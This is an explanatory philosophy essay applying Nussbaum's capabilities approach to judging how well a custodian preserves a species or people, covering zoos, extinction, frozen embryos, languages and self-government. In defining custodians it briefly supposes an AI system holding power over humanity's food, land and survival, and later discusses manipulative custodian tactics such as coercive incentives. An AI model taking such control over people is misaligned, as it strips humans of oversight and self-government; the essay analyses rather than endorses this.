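# Using the capabilities approach to judge whether a species or a people has been preserved well

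## What the capabilities approach measures

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well lives are going by what those living them are actually able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s as a criticism of how economists measured welfare. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later made it into a theory of the minimum that justice requires, first for people and then for animals that can feel. People usually use it to compare countries and argue about constitutions, but it is also suited to judging how well a surviving species or people has been preserved, which conservation figures leave open.

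Suppose two populations of two hundred elephants have the same birth rate, death rate and health. The first ranges over a large territory. Its females live in a matriarchal herd, and its grown males live alone and meet up with the herd from time to time, as Nussbaum described elephant society to McCordick in *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*. The second lives behind a fence, in groups that a manager put together. A census and a veterinary survey would show no difference between the two populations, but they differ in how far the elephants can walk, whom they can live with, and whether a young male can leave. Two villages could differ in a similar way if the people in one can move away or change how the village is run, while the people in the other can do neither.

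The capabilities approach measures the range of things each person can do with what they have. Nobody defends a head count as a complete measure, and the more serious rivals measure what a population has or how satisfied it is. Sen originally argued that measures of resources and of satisfaction both leave out what people can do. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) sets out his case, from a 1979 lecture, using two people with identical resources, one of whom uses a wheelchair. She can reach fewer places and must spend part of her money on the wheelchair, so equal resources leave her with fewer ways of living to choose from. A utilitarian, who measures welfare by pleasure or happiness, might give her more until she is as happy as the other person. But if she is happy with very little and the able-bodied person is hard to please, the same rule gives the extra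 money to him.

The range of things a person can do and be with given resources depends on their body, on law and custom, and on their physical surroundings. The literature calls these "conversion factors". The same applies to a population in someone's care. Hectares of land and tonnes of feed are inputs, and listing them does not show what the animals can do.

Sen treated capabilities mainly as the right measure for comparing lives, and he helped shape the United Nations' Human Development Reports along those lines. He never fixed a list of the most important capabilities or a level that everyone must reach. Nussbaum (2011) does both in *Creating Capabilities* because she wants principles that could go in a constitution, which has to specify what it protects. Her theory is also narrower than Sen's. It specifies a social minimum rather than a complete account of a good life, because she thinks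 citizens with different religions and philosophies should be able to accept it. In judging preservation, one could use Sen's version to rank two reserves, but it sets no level at which either would be good enough.

### From functioning to combined capability

A functioning is a doing or a being, such as eating, playing, voting or, in one of Nussbaum's examples, lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something valuable, whether or not its holder takes it up. Nussbaum told McCordick that she means "the space for choice". This can be confusing because in ordinary English, and in talk about AI systems, a capability is a skill or a level of performance. In Sen's standard illustration, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same nutritional functioning because both go without food, but the one who is fasting could eat.

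Nussbaum further divides capabilities into basic, internal and combined, which can be illustrated with political speech. A newborn girl has the innate equipment for language, which Nussbaum calls a basic capability. (Sen uses the same term for the elementary freedoms a person needs to escape severe poverty.) With food, company and schooling, the girl develops the ability to follow and make political arguments, which is an internal capability. If her government jails its critics, she has only the internal capability. Once she can speak without fear of arrest, at a meeting she is able to get to, she has a combined capability, which is a developed ability together with the outside conditions that let her use it. Actually speaking is the functioning. If she chooses to stay at home that evening, she still has the combined capability, so the approach does not count her silence as a loss.

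Nussbaum argues that a just society owes people combined capability, which requires both developed abilities and the opportunity to use them. A state may educate people well but then silence them. It may also hold open elections but do so little about health and education that the poor can hardly take part, as Nussbaum finds in some Indian states. A legal right is also not enough if a person can't exercise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who may legally vote but has no means of reaching her nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away.

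Nussbaum admits that the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp, because people usually acquire an ability by using it and may lose it when they have no chance to use it. I think this matters in practice for animals or people in confinement. A keeper who takes away only the opportunity may eventually destroy the ability too, and restoring the opportunity will not then bring the ability back.

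The capabilities approach makes opportunity the goal, but some who use it would let a keeper simply ensure, in some cases, that people are healthy and occupied. The philosopher Richard Arneson, for example, has defended policies that push people into healthy lifestyles. Nussbaum disagrees with him because she values choice, but she makes exceptions. Adults may require some functionings of children, such as going to school, because adult capability depends on them. A government must also treat people with respect, rather than offer respect as an option they can decline.

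### The ten central capabilities

Most things a creature might be able to do don't matter for justice. Nussbaum's example is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. She identifies the ones that do matter by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them is not worthy of human dignity. She concedes that dignity is vague and says it has to get its content from its connections with other ideas, such as respect and agency. But it can still guide policy. A child with Down syndrome might be perfectly content without schooling, so a policy aimed at satisfaction could leave her uneducated, whereas respect for her dignity requires developing her mental abilities.

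The result is a list of ten central capabilities, written for humans and open to revision. Each person must have all ten up to a threshold, a minimum level below which their holder suffers injustice. In paraphrase, with italics for the five that a population is most likely to lose while its survival figures stay good, they are:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being well, with enough food and adequate shelter.
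3. *Bodily integrity*: moving freely from place to place, safe from violence, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with the education and free expression that this takes, and having pleasant experiences.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments, without fear blighting one's development.
6. *Practical reason*: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's own life.
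7. *Affiliation*: living with and for others, and having the standing of an equal whom nobody may humiliate.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. *Play*: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment*: politically, taking an effective part in the choices that govern one's life; materially, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

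Nussbaum expects readers to question why play is on her list of capabilities, since it seems unlike the others. She first points to women who do a paid job and then all the housework and care at home. Their lack of leisure damages their health, their friendships and their chances of taking part in politics. She also thinks play is part of what makes a life worth living, apart from its other benefits.

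Two rules govern the use of the list. The first is that a surplus of one capability does not make up for a shortage of another. People whose constitution promises religious freedom have a claim against a government that violates it, even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. A custodian therefore cannot make up for a loss of affiliation with better medicine. The second is that practical reason and affiliation must, on Nussbaum's view, be part of all the others. Feeding people well is therefore not enough if they have no say in planning their own health and nutrition, because they are then "being taken care of the way we take care of infants".

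### Why the approach extends to animals

Nussbaum and Sen developed the approach with humans in mind, but Nussbaum also drew on Aristotle, who looked for a common explanation of how all animals, including humans, move towards what they want. *Working with and for Animals* (Nussbaum, 2017) extends the approach by attributing dignity to other animals too, with as many kinds of dignity as there are forms of life. Each animal should therefore have a chance to flourish in its own way. The headings of the list of human capabilities then serve as a first guide to what to look for in each species.

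Nussbaum holds that only sentient creatures have such a claim. She explained sentience to the Boston Review as having "somebody at home inside", a point of view on the world. Feeling pain is one part of it. Sentience matters because she defines injustice as the wrongful thwarting of a creature that is striving for something, and she thinks a creature without perceptions and desires does not strive in that sense. The thwarting can be negligent as well as deliberate, according to a definition of hers quoted in The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*. On this view, plants have no claims of justice, though she holds that humans may have other ethical duties towards them.

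Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach in opposition to two other theories. She calls one of them the "So Like Us" approach. It belongs to Steven Wise, the activist who led the Nonhuman Rights Project. He sought limited legal personhood for captive chimpanzees because they resemble humans in self-awareness and intelligence, and he extended the argument to the other great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins. Nussbaum objects that this does nothing for pigs and chickens, and that it keeps the old picture of a ladder of nature with humans at the top. She sees only different lives suited to different places. The approach also focuses on the wrong behaviour. Wise made much of apes that use sign language, but apes don't use it when they live apart from humans, so the skill is little evidence of how well they are living, even if people value it.

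Wise defended the appeal to likeness as a strategy, arguing that judges will protect the animals most like themselves first and others may follow. Nussbaum replies that people will sooner or later notice the change of rationale. Her reply is a guess about persuasion, and Wise might have been right about the courts. But her objection to likeness as a standard of value does not depend on that guess. Anyone who judges a population by its resemblance to themselves will miss whatever is particular to that population's life.

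The other rival is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, which Nussbaum thinks is better because it includes every creature that can suffer. Her first complaint is that adding up pleasures and pains gives a total or an average but sets no minimum below which no individual may fall. If the total is what counts, breeding creatures with wretched lives can even improve the world, provided that each life contains slightly more pleasure than pain, so a breeding programme could score well just by producing enough animals.

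She also objects that a single scale of pleasure and pain leaves out the separate value of free movement, company or a suitable habitat. Utilitarians can answer that confinement and isolation cause misery, which the scale does measure. That is often true, but an animal born in captivity may not miss a habitat it has never known (economists call this adaptive preference), and then there is no misery to measure.

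Nussbaum's last complaint is about agency. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user the experience of eating or talking with friends while the user did nothing, and he expected most people to refuse it. Nussbaum says that animals, too, care about acting for themselves. She asserts this more than she shows it, and it is surely easier to establish for some species than for others. But if she is right about even some of them, a fully contented population could still lack something very important to it.

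A 2016 court case gives some idea of what Nussbaum's approach measures. A United States appeals court ruled against a Navy sonar programme under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, noting that sound below 180 decibels could make marine mammals stop communicating, foraging or mating, or separate from their calves. Nussbaum told McCordick that earlier courts had looked for physical pain, and that there was none in this case. The example is less clear-cut than she would like, because the judges also mentioned stress, which a utilitarian would count, and much of the opinion depends on the wording of the statute. But most of the harms the court listed are interrupted activities.

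### Preserved populations and their custodians

A preserved population is a group of animals or people that depends on a custodian to survive. The custodian has the power to keep the group alive and sets the conditions of its life. Zoos are custodians, as are states that control the land and supplies of a people under their protection, and an AI system that held such power over humanity would be one too. A population counts as preserved whether it lives well or badly.

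People can be custodians of a species without having chosen the role or even noticed it. Nussbaum writes in *What Humans Owe Animals* that no non-human animal escapes human domination, on land, at sea or in the air. The freest land animals, she told the Boston Review, live in large refuges that humans police, and whales die from swallowing plastic. If she is right, wild and captive populations differ in degree, and many species already have unwitting custodians.

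A survey of present conditions also cannot show whether a dependent population will keep its capabilities. Nussbaum takes the idea of capability security from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who argue that people need to be able to count on a capability in future as well as have it now. Her example is Vasanti, a poor woman in the Indian state of Gujarat. While Vasanti lived on a loan from her brothers, she had a range of opportunities in work and health, but they could call in the loan or turn her out of the house whenever they liked. A later loan from SEWA, a women's organisation, was hers as long as she worked regularly and kept up the payments. Feeling safe is not enough, since a government could trick people into feeling safe when they are not. Most preserved populations are closer to Vasanti's first position than to her second, so a custodian's good record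 does not show what would stop the custodian from changing course.

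## Deciding whose lives are judged: individuals, species or peoples

Conservation schemes in Scotland encourage landowners to kill grey squirrels, which people introduced there, so that the native red squirrel can survive. Someone who judges the schemes by the red squirrel's survival may think they are going well, but someone who judges them by how each squirrel fares would have to justify killing many grey squirrels. Cripps (2010), in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World*, uses the case to show that justice for individual animals and justice for species can conflict. A custodian's record can likewise look good or bad depending on whether we apply the list of capabilities to individuals, to the species or, among humans, to a people as a whole.

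### Nussbaum's choice of the individual

Nussbaum judges the lives of individual creatures, and in *Beyond "Compassion and Humanity"* (2004) she attaches no importance to larger numbers as such. She cares about the well-being of the creatures that exist and the harm people do when they blight those creatures' powers. She keeps this position in her 2023 book *Justice for Animals*, where she says law and politics must respect the dignity of each "individual creature" (quoted in *Can Applied Ethics Lead to Justice for Animals*).

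One reason is that she objects to adding up welfare across individuals, as utilitarians do. A custodian who owed justice only to the species could let some members suffer for the good of the rest, and she wants nobody to treat one creature as a means to the ends of others. She also thinks that a species has no point of view from which it could lose anything. "Species as such do not suffer loss," she writes in *They can think, feel pain, love. Isn’t it time animals had rights?* (2023), an extract from the book.

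Extinction can still be unjust on this view, but only because of what happens to individuals in the process. In 2004 Nussbaum held that the extinction of a species would carry little weight as a matter of justice if it had nothing to do with human action affecting individual creatures, though it might matter for aesthetic or other ethical reasons. In fact species are dying out because people kill their members and damage their habitats. In the 2023 extract she makes the stronger claim that extinction never happens without massive suffering. Her examples are a polar bear starving on an ice floe, an orphan elephant without care or company as the species dwindles, and songbirds dying because they can't breathe the air.

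This is believable for most extinctions today, which she says are happening at 1,000 to 10,000 times the natural rate. But "never" is too strong, because a population could stop breeding while its members lived comfortably into old age. Her main objection to extinction would then not apply.

Another of Nussbaum's reasons to preserve species is that they help create the diverse ecosystems in which animals can live well. She allows that this might justify stopping even a natural extinction. But this reason is much weaker for a species that survives only in zoos, because it no longer supports any ecosystem.

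A test based on individuals can show how well the members of a preserved population are living, but not that the population ought to exist. The species still matters as a benchmark, because what counts as a decent life for a tiger depends on what tigers are like.

### A large population against a small one

A crowded reserve might hold 2,000 elephants, all below the threshold for free movement and affiliation, while a spacious one holds 200, all above every threshold. If each elephant's pleasure minus its pain could be measured, and came to 1 in the crowded reserve and 8 in the spacious one, the totals would be 2,000 and 1,600. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would therefore prefer the crowded reserve. On Nussbaum's view, the crowded reserve contains 2,000 victims of injustice and the spacious one contains none, and the custodian gets no credit for the 1,800 extra lives. The meat industry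 also brings countless animals into the world, and Nussbaum doubts that their births are a good thing if the animals exist only as tools.

The comparison is harder when both reserves have elephants below a threshold. Suppose the large reserve has 100 out of 2,000 below it and the small one has 40 out of 200. The large reserve has more victims, but the small one has a higher rate (20% against 5%). Nussbaum's theory doesn't settle which is worse, because it treats every shortfall as an injustice and rules out adding up the goods of different lives. A custodian should probably report both the number and the rate.

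Numbers also matter indirectly. In a passage from *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Cripps quotes, Nussbaum accepts that suitable groups and communities are an important part of how individuals flourish. Six elephants can't maintain the kind of society that a larger population can, which is a reason to want more elephants for the sake of those six.

Preferring the small reserve also doesn't permit the custodian of the large one to kill 1,800 elephants, because each of them already has a claim to live. The custodian could reduce births instead, which among humans raises the question of reproductive choice. Cripps argues that unchecked human population growth is an injustice to other species, because humanity's demand on land and water depends on the number of people as well as on what each consumes. She suggests education and incentives rather than coercion, and thinks it at least arguable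 that people keep their reproductive choice if they can really choose whether to have one or two children. This may be reasonable for a government that people can vote out, but it is less reassuring when a custodian also controls everyone's food and housing, because its incentives may be hard to tell from threats.

### A population that ends without births

Suppose the custodian of the 200 well-kept elephants lets the population die out. No female has another calf, nobody kills any of the elephants, and the last one dies of old age. On the face of it, no individual has lost its life early, so this outcome seems to pass a test that counts only individuals.

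Much depends on why there are no births. A custodian who sterilised people against their will would violate their bodily integrity. Nussbaum is more willing to accept contraception for animals, which she prefers to killing as a way of controlling their numbers. But contraception that prevents all births also stops every female from raising young, and it leaves the youngest elephants with fewer and fewer companions until one is alone. Even a painless ending would therefore probably fail the last few elephants on affiliation and emotions. It would be closer to harmless for a short-lived, solitary species that doesn't look after its young.

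The case also depends on what is bad about death, and Nussbaum changed her mind about this. In 2004, she held that all animals are entitled to continue their lives, whether or not they have a conscious interest in doing so. But she was unsure whether people should stop killing animals for food if the killing were painless and came after a healthy, free-ranging life. By 2006, she was arguing that death frustrates the projects of animals with some sense of their own future. *Justice for Animals* develops this into the "interruption" account, which holds that death harms a creature if it cuts short a life that the creature experiences as unfolding over time and values as such. She thinks that all mammals and birds have lives of this kind, and that people therefore may not kill them for food. She suspects that most fish live in the present, in which case a painless death does not harm them.

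The new account makes little difference if the elephants die in old age and no more calves are conceived, since the elephants die when they would have died anyway and unconceived calves have no projects to interrupt. It makes a large difference to what a custodian may do to hasten the species' end. Painlessly killing the elephants now clearly harms them, whereas Nussbaum was earlier unsure about painless killing. The change goes the other way for fish, because if she is right about their minds, a custodian could painlessly kill the last members of a species without harming any of them. The science is far from settled, though, so the custodian would be taking a considerable risk.

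Cripps discusses a tiger in a zoo, which can't live a full life there. If nobody can release it, the least unjust option for that tiger might be a painless death. She finds an argument against this in the claims of the species, because captive breeding is sometimes a response to the harm people did by hunting tigers and destroying their habitat. A different argument, based on the interruption account, is that the tiger itself would lose something by dying.

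A tiger in a bare cage may have few projects left. If death is bad only because it interrupts projects, a custodian who keeps a population idle makes killing its members less serious, which can't be right. A critic in The New Atlantis finds the interruption of projects too weak a reason to prohibit killing for food, and far too weak to explain why people abhor murder. This is a good objection to treating interruption as the full account of why death is bad. Nussbaum's human list is partly protected from it, because the first item is a life of normal length and doesn't mention projects.

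The end of a human population could interrupt a great deal even if births simply stopped and nobody was killed. People bring up children, teach languages and build institutions that they expect to outlast them. If a custodian prevented all further births, everyone in the last generation would lose projects of this kind, but if that generation had freely decided to have no children, the custodian would have wronged nobody.

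### Embryos and seeds in storage

A custodian might also close the reserve and keep ten thousand frozen elephant embryos. A geneticist could reasonably say that this preserves something, but the embryos are not sentient, so for Nussbaum they have no claims of justice. The freezer contains no one who has or lacks capabilities such as moving freely and playing.

The test therefore gives no score here, which is different from a low score. A low score means that the custodian is treating somebody unjustly. Here there is nobody to treat well or badly, so the custodian can't claim to have passed either. This matters when someone adds up results across several sites. Entering the freezer as a zero would make it look like a zoo that treats its animals terribly, while reporting that it has no animal below a threshold would make it look like one that treats them perfectly. A seed bank gets no score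 for the same reason, though its seeds, unlike the embryos, would never produce anyone whom Nussbaum would count.

Nussbaum sees tragedy in a living creature that never gets to use its basic capabilities, but only if the creature is sentient. An early embryo is not sentient, so her claim does not cover it, even if it already has basic capabilities. If doctors could ever freeze a person in the middle of her life, she would be a harder case, because she would already have had projects.

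Once a custodian revives the embryos and raises the animals, the test applies to every one of them. They may well do badly, because frozen embryos contain the genes but the first animals to grow from them would have no experienced adults of their own kind to learn from. Nussbaum points out that whales, dogs and many birds pass on key parts of their species' behaviour socially as well as genetically. For humans, what was lost would include every language with no speakers left.

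A creature can be below a threshold even if its only alternative was never to exist. This answers a custodian who might say that these animals have no complaint because they would never have existed without the freezer. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it is a serious difficulty for any view that defines harming someone as making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

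### Whether species and ecosystems have claims of their own

Many environmentalists think a theory of justice is flawed if it offers so little basis for judging an extinction in which the last members of a species live comfortably. Newbrook (2017), in *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum’s Capabilities Approach*, accepts most of Nussbaum's case for animals but is uneasy with the idea that the loss of a species is only a matter of what individuals lose. There are at least two ways to extend the theory.

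One option is to drop the condition of sentience. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that every organism, including a plant or a microbe, is a "teleological centre of life" that pursues its own good. Newbrook thinks that the capabilities approach can describe the just treatment of such organisms with relatively little difficulty. But a frozen seed bank would then contain millions of organisms with claims to justice, and since most of them never germinate, even the best-run bank would seem to be a place of mass deprivation. A defender could answer that a dormant seed has lost nothing while it can still grow. But then a bank that never planted any of its seeds could pass the test indefinitely, and the test would have little to do with how anything lives.

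The other way is to give claims to species and ecosystems themselves. The political theorist David Schlosberg argues that natural systems are living entities with their own integrity, and that Nussbaum devalues them by breaking nature up into separate animals. He also rejects her view that people might ideally protect gazelles from tigers, arguing that being food for others is part of how some animals flourish.

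Cripps replies that this is plausible for gazelles as a species, whose numbers predators keep in check, but makes no sense for the gazelle in the tiger's mouth. Hard labour didn't help a Roman slave to flourish, even if Roman society depended on it. She compares the gazelles to ten people in a lifeboat that holds only nine. Each has an interest in somebody going overboard, but not in being the one who goes. If the species has claims alongside its members, a custodian will constantly have to sacrifice one to the other.

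Cripps thinks the theory can handle some of these conflicts. Where people caused the problem, as with the grey squirrels, they have already wronged the native species and may put that right by the least painful means. But predation is how ecosystems normally work, and no policy can bring both the tiger and the gazelle up to the threshold. Ecosystems also have no fixed boundaries and keep changing, so it's unclear which one a custodian would have to preserve, and in what state. Her criticism of Schlosberg is harsh, but it gives good reasons not to judge an ecosystem by a test designed for individuals.

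On Nussbaum's individualist view, every wild animal has claims, and people must help animals as well as refrain from harming them. This seems to give people a duty to manage the wild. Nussbaum accepts this in principle and calls for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". In the extreme, every wild animal would become a member of a preserved population. Newbrook objects that such a project lacks humility, because it makes humans dominant over other species and overestimates human moral authority. Nussbaum partly anticipates this objection. She counts a species' autonomy in pursuing its own way of life as part of its members' good, and recommends creating habitats for tigers rather than running their lives for them. A custodian should therefore not be able to improve its score just by taking over more of what the animals could do for themselves.

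Newbrook concludes that a species can't be a subject of capabilities justice, but that people who want to live virtuously have good reasons to care about extinction. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, in which a moral theory is like a map that can leave out some features of a landscape and still be good, as a road map can without showing altitude. Newbrook's solution seems better, because the duty to keep a species going can rest on other grounds, such as biodiversity or virtue, without making the judgement of how its members live any less strict.

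### Whether a people can hold a capability

A people is a more plausible claimant than a species, since its members can deliberate together, make decisions and sign agreements. Several writers on the capabilities approach think its usual focus on individuals misses something about groups. The economist Frances Stewart argues that the groups people belong to affect their well-being directly and also shape what they want. Solava Ibrahim, who studied self-help groups among poor Egyptians, uses the term "collective capabilities" for capabilities that people can gain only by acting together. Schlosberg and David Carruthers go further in their work on Indigenous environmental disputes and argue that a community's ability to function as a community is itself at stake.

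A capability may belong to each member of a group even if it takes the group to supply it. The group may also have a good of its own, beyond what its members get from it. These two claims are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to look for cases in which the group does better while its members do worse.

Being able to hold a conversation in a language is a combined capability that depends on other people speaking it too, so no custodian can give it to one person alone. If a custodian scatters a language's 300 speakers among distant towns, each of them loses that capability, and a test applied to individuals can record 300 losses. Suppose instead that the young people have good schools in the language and nobody penalises them for using it, but most of them prefer another one. The old speakers lose company, which matters, but the young lose nothing that they were prevented from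 keeping. If the custodian then forbids the young to leave or to learn the other language, their first language may survive, but its speakers will lose freedom of movement and much of their practical reason. Someone who thinks that the language is a good of the group itself has to count its survival as at least some compensation for this harm to individuals. It seems better to treat the language as a good of individuals that only a group can supply.

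Self-government is a harder case, because no one can do it alone. Suppose a larger state absorbs a small self-governing community and gives every member an equal vote. Each person's formal political rights are as good as before, and perhaps better, but most members might say they had lost something important. A test applied to individuals can capture much of this loss if it considers what each member can decide, and with whom. Members used to decide, with others who shared their way of life, how they would live, but now each has one vote among millions on the same matters. They have lost some control over their environment, and probably some affiliation too, even though they can still vote.

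This leaves out the question of who has the authority to give up self-government. One member can't consent to the end of the community on behalf of the others, and a custodian who persuaded members one at a time, without any of them knowing what the others had decided, would not have the community's agreement. There is a good case for letting a people hold rights collectively, and negotiate or refuse as a body, even if those rights are justified by what they do for its members.

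A custodian should still score each individual separately. A community may govern itself while its women have no say in its decisions, or keep its language while its leaders punish anyone who criticises them. A single score for the people would hide these problems, and so would an average if most members were doing well. The custodian can ask the community as a body what it wants, but also has to find out what each member is able to do within it.

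## Writing the list for a form of life

A custodian who judges each animal separately still has to know what a good life for that animal would contain. Nussbaum's benchmark is the species norm, meaning a species' characteristic form of life, ethically evaluated. Each species therefore gets its own list of capabilities. Nussbaum (2003) set out this norm in a lecture that she reworked as her 2004 chapter *Beyond "Compassion and Humanity"*. Ideally, according to the Los Angeles Times op-ed *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022), all nations would agree on a legally enforceable constitution for each species.

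### From observation to a list

Writing the list starts with finding out how the creature lives. Nussbaum told McCordick that this takes people who know the animal very well and report on it reliably. Some scientists have lived among baboons or elephants for years, and the behavioural ecologist Frances White has spent 30 years describing how chimpanzees and bonobos settle conflicts and teach their young the rules of the group. Whales and dolphins are harder to study because nobody can live with them in the same way. Even so, Nussbaum says that a dolphin needs a pod of some 35 to 40 others.

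Researchers can only record what animals do in the places where they are observed. Someone who had only studied dolphins in tanks might conclude that dolphins live in groups of four. The list for a preserved population should therefore be based on evidence from animals outside the custodian's control, if any remain, preferably gathered by observers the custodian doesn't pay.

The next step is to decide which of the creature's powers are good and which are central to its life. A full record of chimpanzee behaviour includes grooming and tool use, but also killing infants. Observation alone can't show which of these a custodian should protect.

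Finally, someone has to translate each heading of the human list into questions about the species. Nussbaum admits that parts of the list, such as freedom of the press, fit other animals badly, but she keeps the broad headings. The table gives her animal version of the five capabilities most at risk in a preserved population. The questions are adapted from her 2017 article, and most of the guidance comes from her 2004 chapter.

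| Heading | What to ask about the species | Nussbaum's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | How does it like to move about, and which human acts damage its body? | Probably ban the declawing of cats, even when it is painless. Allow training that develops an animal's characteristic abilities. |
| Affiliation | What groups does it form, and how do their members communicate? | Let it form its usual bonds. Make its relations with humans rewarding and reciprocal, and give it a respected public status. |
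| Play | How does it play and enjoy itself? | Provide space, light, things to stimulate the senses and, above all, others of its kind. |
| Practical reason | How far can it frame goals and plan its life? | Support whatever capacity it has, with room to move and a variety of things to do. |
| Control over one's environment | Which objects and places does it need to control? | Give it legal entitlements that a guardian can defend in court, and protect its habitat as the law protects property. |

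The same heading can require very different things for different species. A house cat doesn't need the enormous range an elephant does, as a review in Asterisk of Nussbaum's 2023 book points out, and polar bears don't need the social groups that dolphins do.

The list includes harms that a test based on pain would miss. Nussbaum objects to declawing a cat even if the vet uses anaesthetic and the cat feels no pain afterwards, because it can no longer live in its characteristic way. Her guidance on affiliation is harder to accept. She thinks animals are entitled to a dignified legal status whether or not they understand it, but it is unclear what a chicken without that status would lose besides the protection it brings.

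Nussbaum starts from a list written for humans, although she criticises Steven Wise for valuing animals by their likeness to humans. Its headings only suggest what to look for, and the answers come from studying the species. The greater risk is that the headings miss activities that are important to some animals. She thinks they cover everything, but she leaves the list open to additions and deletions.

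### Why Nussbaum does not copy nature

The Five Freedoms, a widely used standard of animal welfare, include the freedom to express normal behaviour. Asterisk argues that in practice this leads to much the same recommendations as Nussbaum's approach. Protecting whatever a species normally does would be simpler, but it would skip the evaluation, because "normal" only describes what most members of a species do.

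Nussbaum rejects the idea that nature is wise and harmonious and that all would be well if people stopped interfering. She cites John Stuart Mill's essay "Nature", which describes nature as violent, wasteful and harsh to both humans and animals. She adds that ecologists now emphasise how unstable nature is, and that many ecosystems people admire as natural survive partly because of human intervention. Her list for humans isn't a description of human behaviour, since people everywhere have tendencies to harm one another and no just constitution protects those tendencies.

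The list is harder to write for predators. People can learn to live well without killing, but a lion that never uses its predatory powers seems to suffer greatly. Nussbaum therefore distinguishes killing small animals from exercising a predatory nature. The list can omit the killing, which she thinks has no value in itself. Exercising a predatory nature may have value, because an animal that can't do so may feel painful frustration. She cites the Bronx Zoo, which gave a tiger a large ball on a rope, with enough weight and resistance to stand in for a gazelle. "The tiger seems satisfied," she writes, and she thinks such substitutes are the best solution wherever predators live under direct human control.

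This is hard to reconcile with what she says about declawing. She objects to declawing even if the cat feels nothing, but she values the tiger's predatory activity because it prevents frustration and accepts the ball because the tiger seems satisfied. By that reasoning, a tiger that had never learned to want to hunt might not even need the ball, which is the same weakness she finds in utilitarianism.

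A better defence of the ball is that it lets the tiger pounce, grip and pull, so the tiger still uses its powers. But it gives the tiger no chance to stalk or to choose what to chase. The custodian also withholds live prey for the gazelle's sake rather than the tiger's. It should list hunting as something that matters in a tiger's life, and state separately that it withholds part of this for the sake of other animals. Leaving hunting off the list would leave the tiger's loss unrecorded.

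### Choosing a baseline

For a wild species, it seems better to use life in the wild today as evidence of what the animals do, and to set the standard for health by what a healthy animal of that kind can manage. Nussbaum starts with life in the wild, asking how long the animals normally live there and what groups they form. But that life can be short and hungry, so matching it can be too low a standard for health. If nine in ten of a species' young die in their first year in the wild, a custodian who saved the young and killed every adult in its prime could still raise the average lifespan above the wild average.

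Today's wild may be a poor guide, because humans have fenced, drained or polluted so much of it. Older records can show how a species lived when it had more room. Using a historical baseline is also difficult, because any date is somewhat arbitrary and the old habitat may no longer exist. If the animals once learned their routes from their elders, the living ones may not know where to go. But the baseline also helps show who is responsible for what a species has lost. Crescenzo (2016), in *Nonhuman Animals and the Promise of the Capabilities Approach*, argues that people's responsibilities to animals depend partly on how people have made them vulnerable to harm. By this reasoning, a custodian who drained a marsh owes its birds more than one who took it over after it was dry.

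Domesticated animals need a different baseline, because a border collie would not do well if its owner treated it as a wolf. Nussbaum recommends an intelligent paternalism for domestic animals, which includes training and can include strenuous training in a breed's special excellences. Herding suits a collie because it gives the dog plenty to do. But breeders have also produced dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, and difficulty breathing is typical of those breeds too. A breed's form of life therefore needs the same ethical evaluation as a wild one.

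The danger is larger if the custodian does the breeding. Over twenty generations it could produce placid animals that rarely move, and then point out that they have everything their kind needs. One way to prevent this is to fix the baseline at what the animals' ancestors could do when the custodian took over. The custodian would then have to show that any later change had given the animals at least as much as it took away.

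### The adaptability objection

A custodian might also propose a form of life that the species has never led but could get used to. In *Justice for Animals*, Nussbaum concludes that people should keep city cats indoors, even though roaming is typical of cats, because cars, viruses and other animals injure them and shorten their lives. She argues that cats are adaptable and can get used to living indoors. She also thinks that a zoo could benefit some animals by protecting them from hunger and disease, provided they can still express a reasonable amount of their typical behaviour.

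OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a critical review of the book of the same name, objects that this loses much of what made the approach attractive. A list based on the species' typical life was supposed to show what is wrong with a zoo that treats its animals kindly but leaves them with impoverished lives. If typical behaviour can change, it is hard to tell an unacceptable intrusion from new conditions the animal should adapt to. The reviewer thinks the logical conclusion is "paternalism run wild", with every animal under human control.

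This is a serious objection, because any population that has survived captivity has adapted to it in some sense. If adaptation were enough to show that a population had been preserved well, nearly every custodian would pass.

People use "adapting" to mean two different things. An indoor cat that climbs shelves, stalks toys and chooses between several rooms has found new ways to use its old powers. A cat that sleeps all day because there is nothing to do has also got used to its conditions, but only by giving up most of what cats do. Someone using Nussbaum's list can accept the first kind of adaptation and condemn the second.

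The custodian's reasons for confining an animal also matter. Nussbaum argues for keeping cats indoors because roaming, one capability, threatens others, the cat's life and health. That argument doesn't justify confining an animal so that visitors can see it. Nor should a custodian be able to justify confinement by citing dangers it could reasonably remove. For example, a town could slow its traffic before confining all its cats.

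Even with these limits, the list is no longer grounds for condemning captivity in itself. It has to be applied separately to each species and place, and some captive animals might pass. This is weaker than the reviewer wants, but it still rules out keeping a species in confinement if its central activities have no workable substitute there.

### Moral individualism

Some philosophers think a creature's species shouldn't matter. James Rachels called his version of this view moral individualism, and held that how we should treat a creature depends on its own capacities, whatever group it belongs to. Nussbaum agrees with much of this. She accepts that it makes no sense to complain that a worm lacks autonomy or that a rabbit can't vote, and that creatures with more complex capacities can suffer more kinds of harm. She also agrees that this doesn't make their lives worth more as a matter of justice.

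Defenders of animals often point out that some chimpanzees have capacities similar to those of young children or people with severe mental disabilities. Nussbaum replies that similar capacities can mean very different things in the lives of different species. A chimpanzee without language may be flourishing, because it communicates well with other chimpanzees. A child with a mental disability may be cut off from much of the life around her, and she can't flourish as a chimpanzee instead. Society therefore owes her healthcare and schooling designed to include her as far as possible, but it doesn't owe chimpanzees expensive language lessons.

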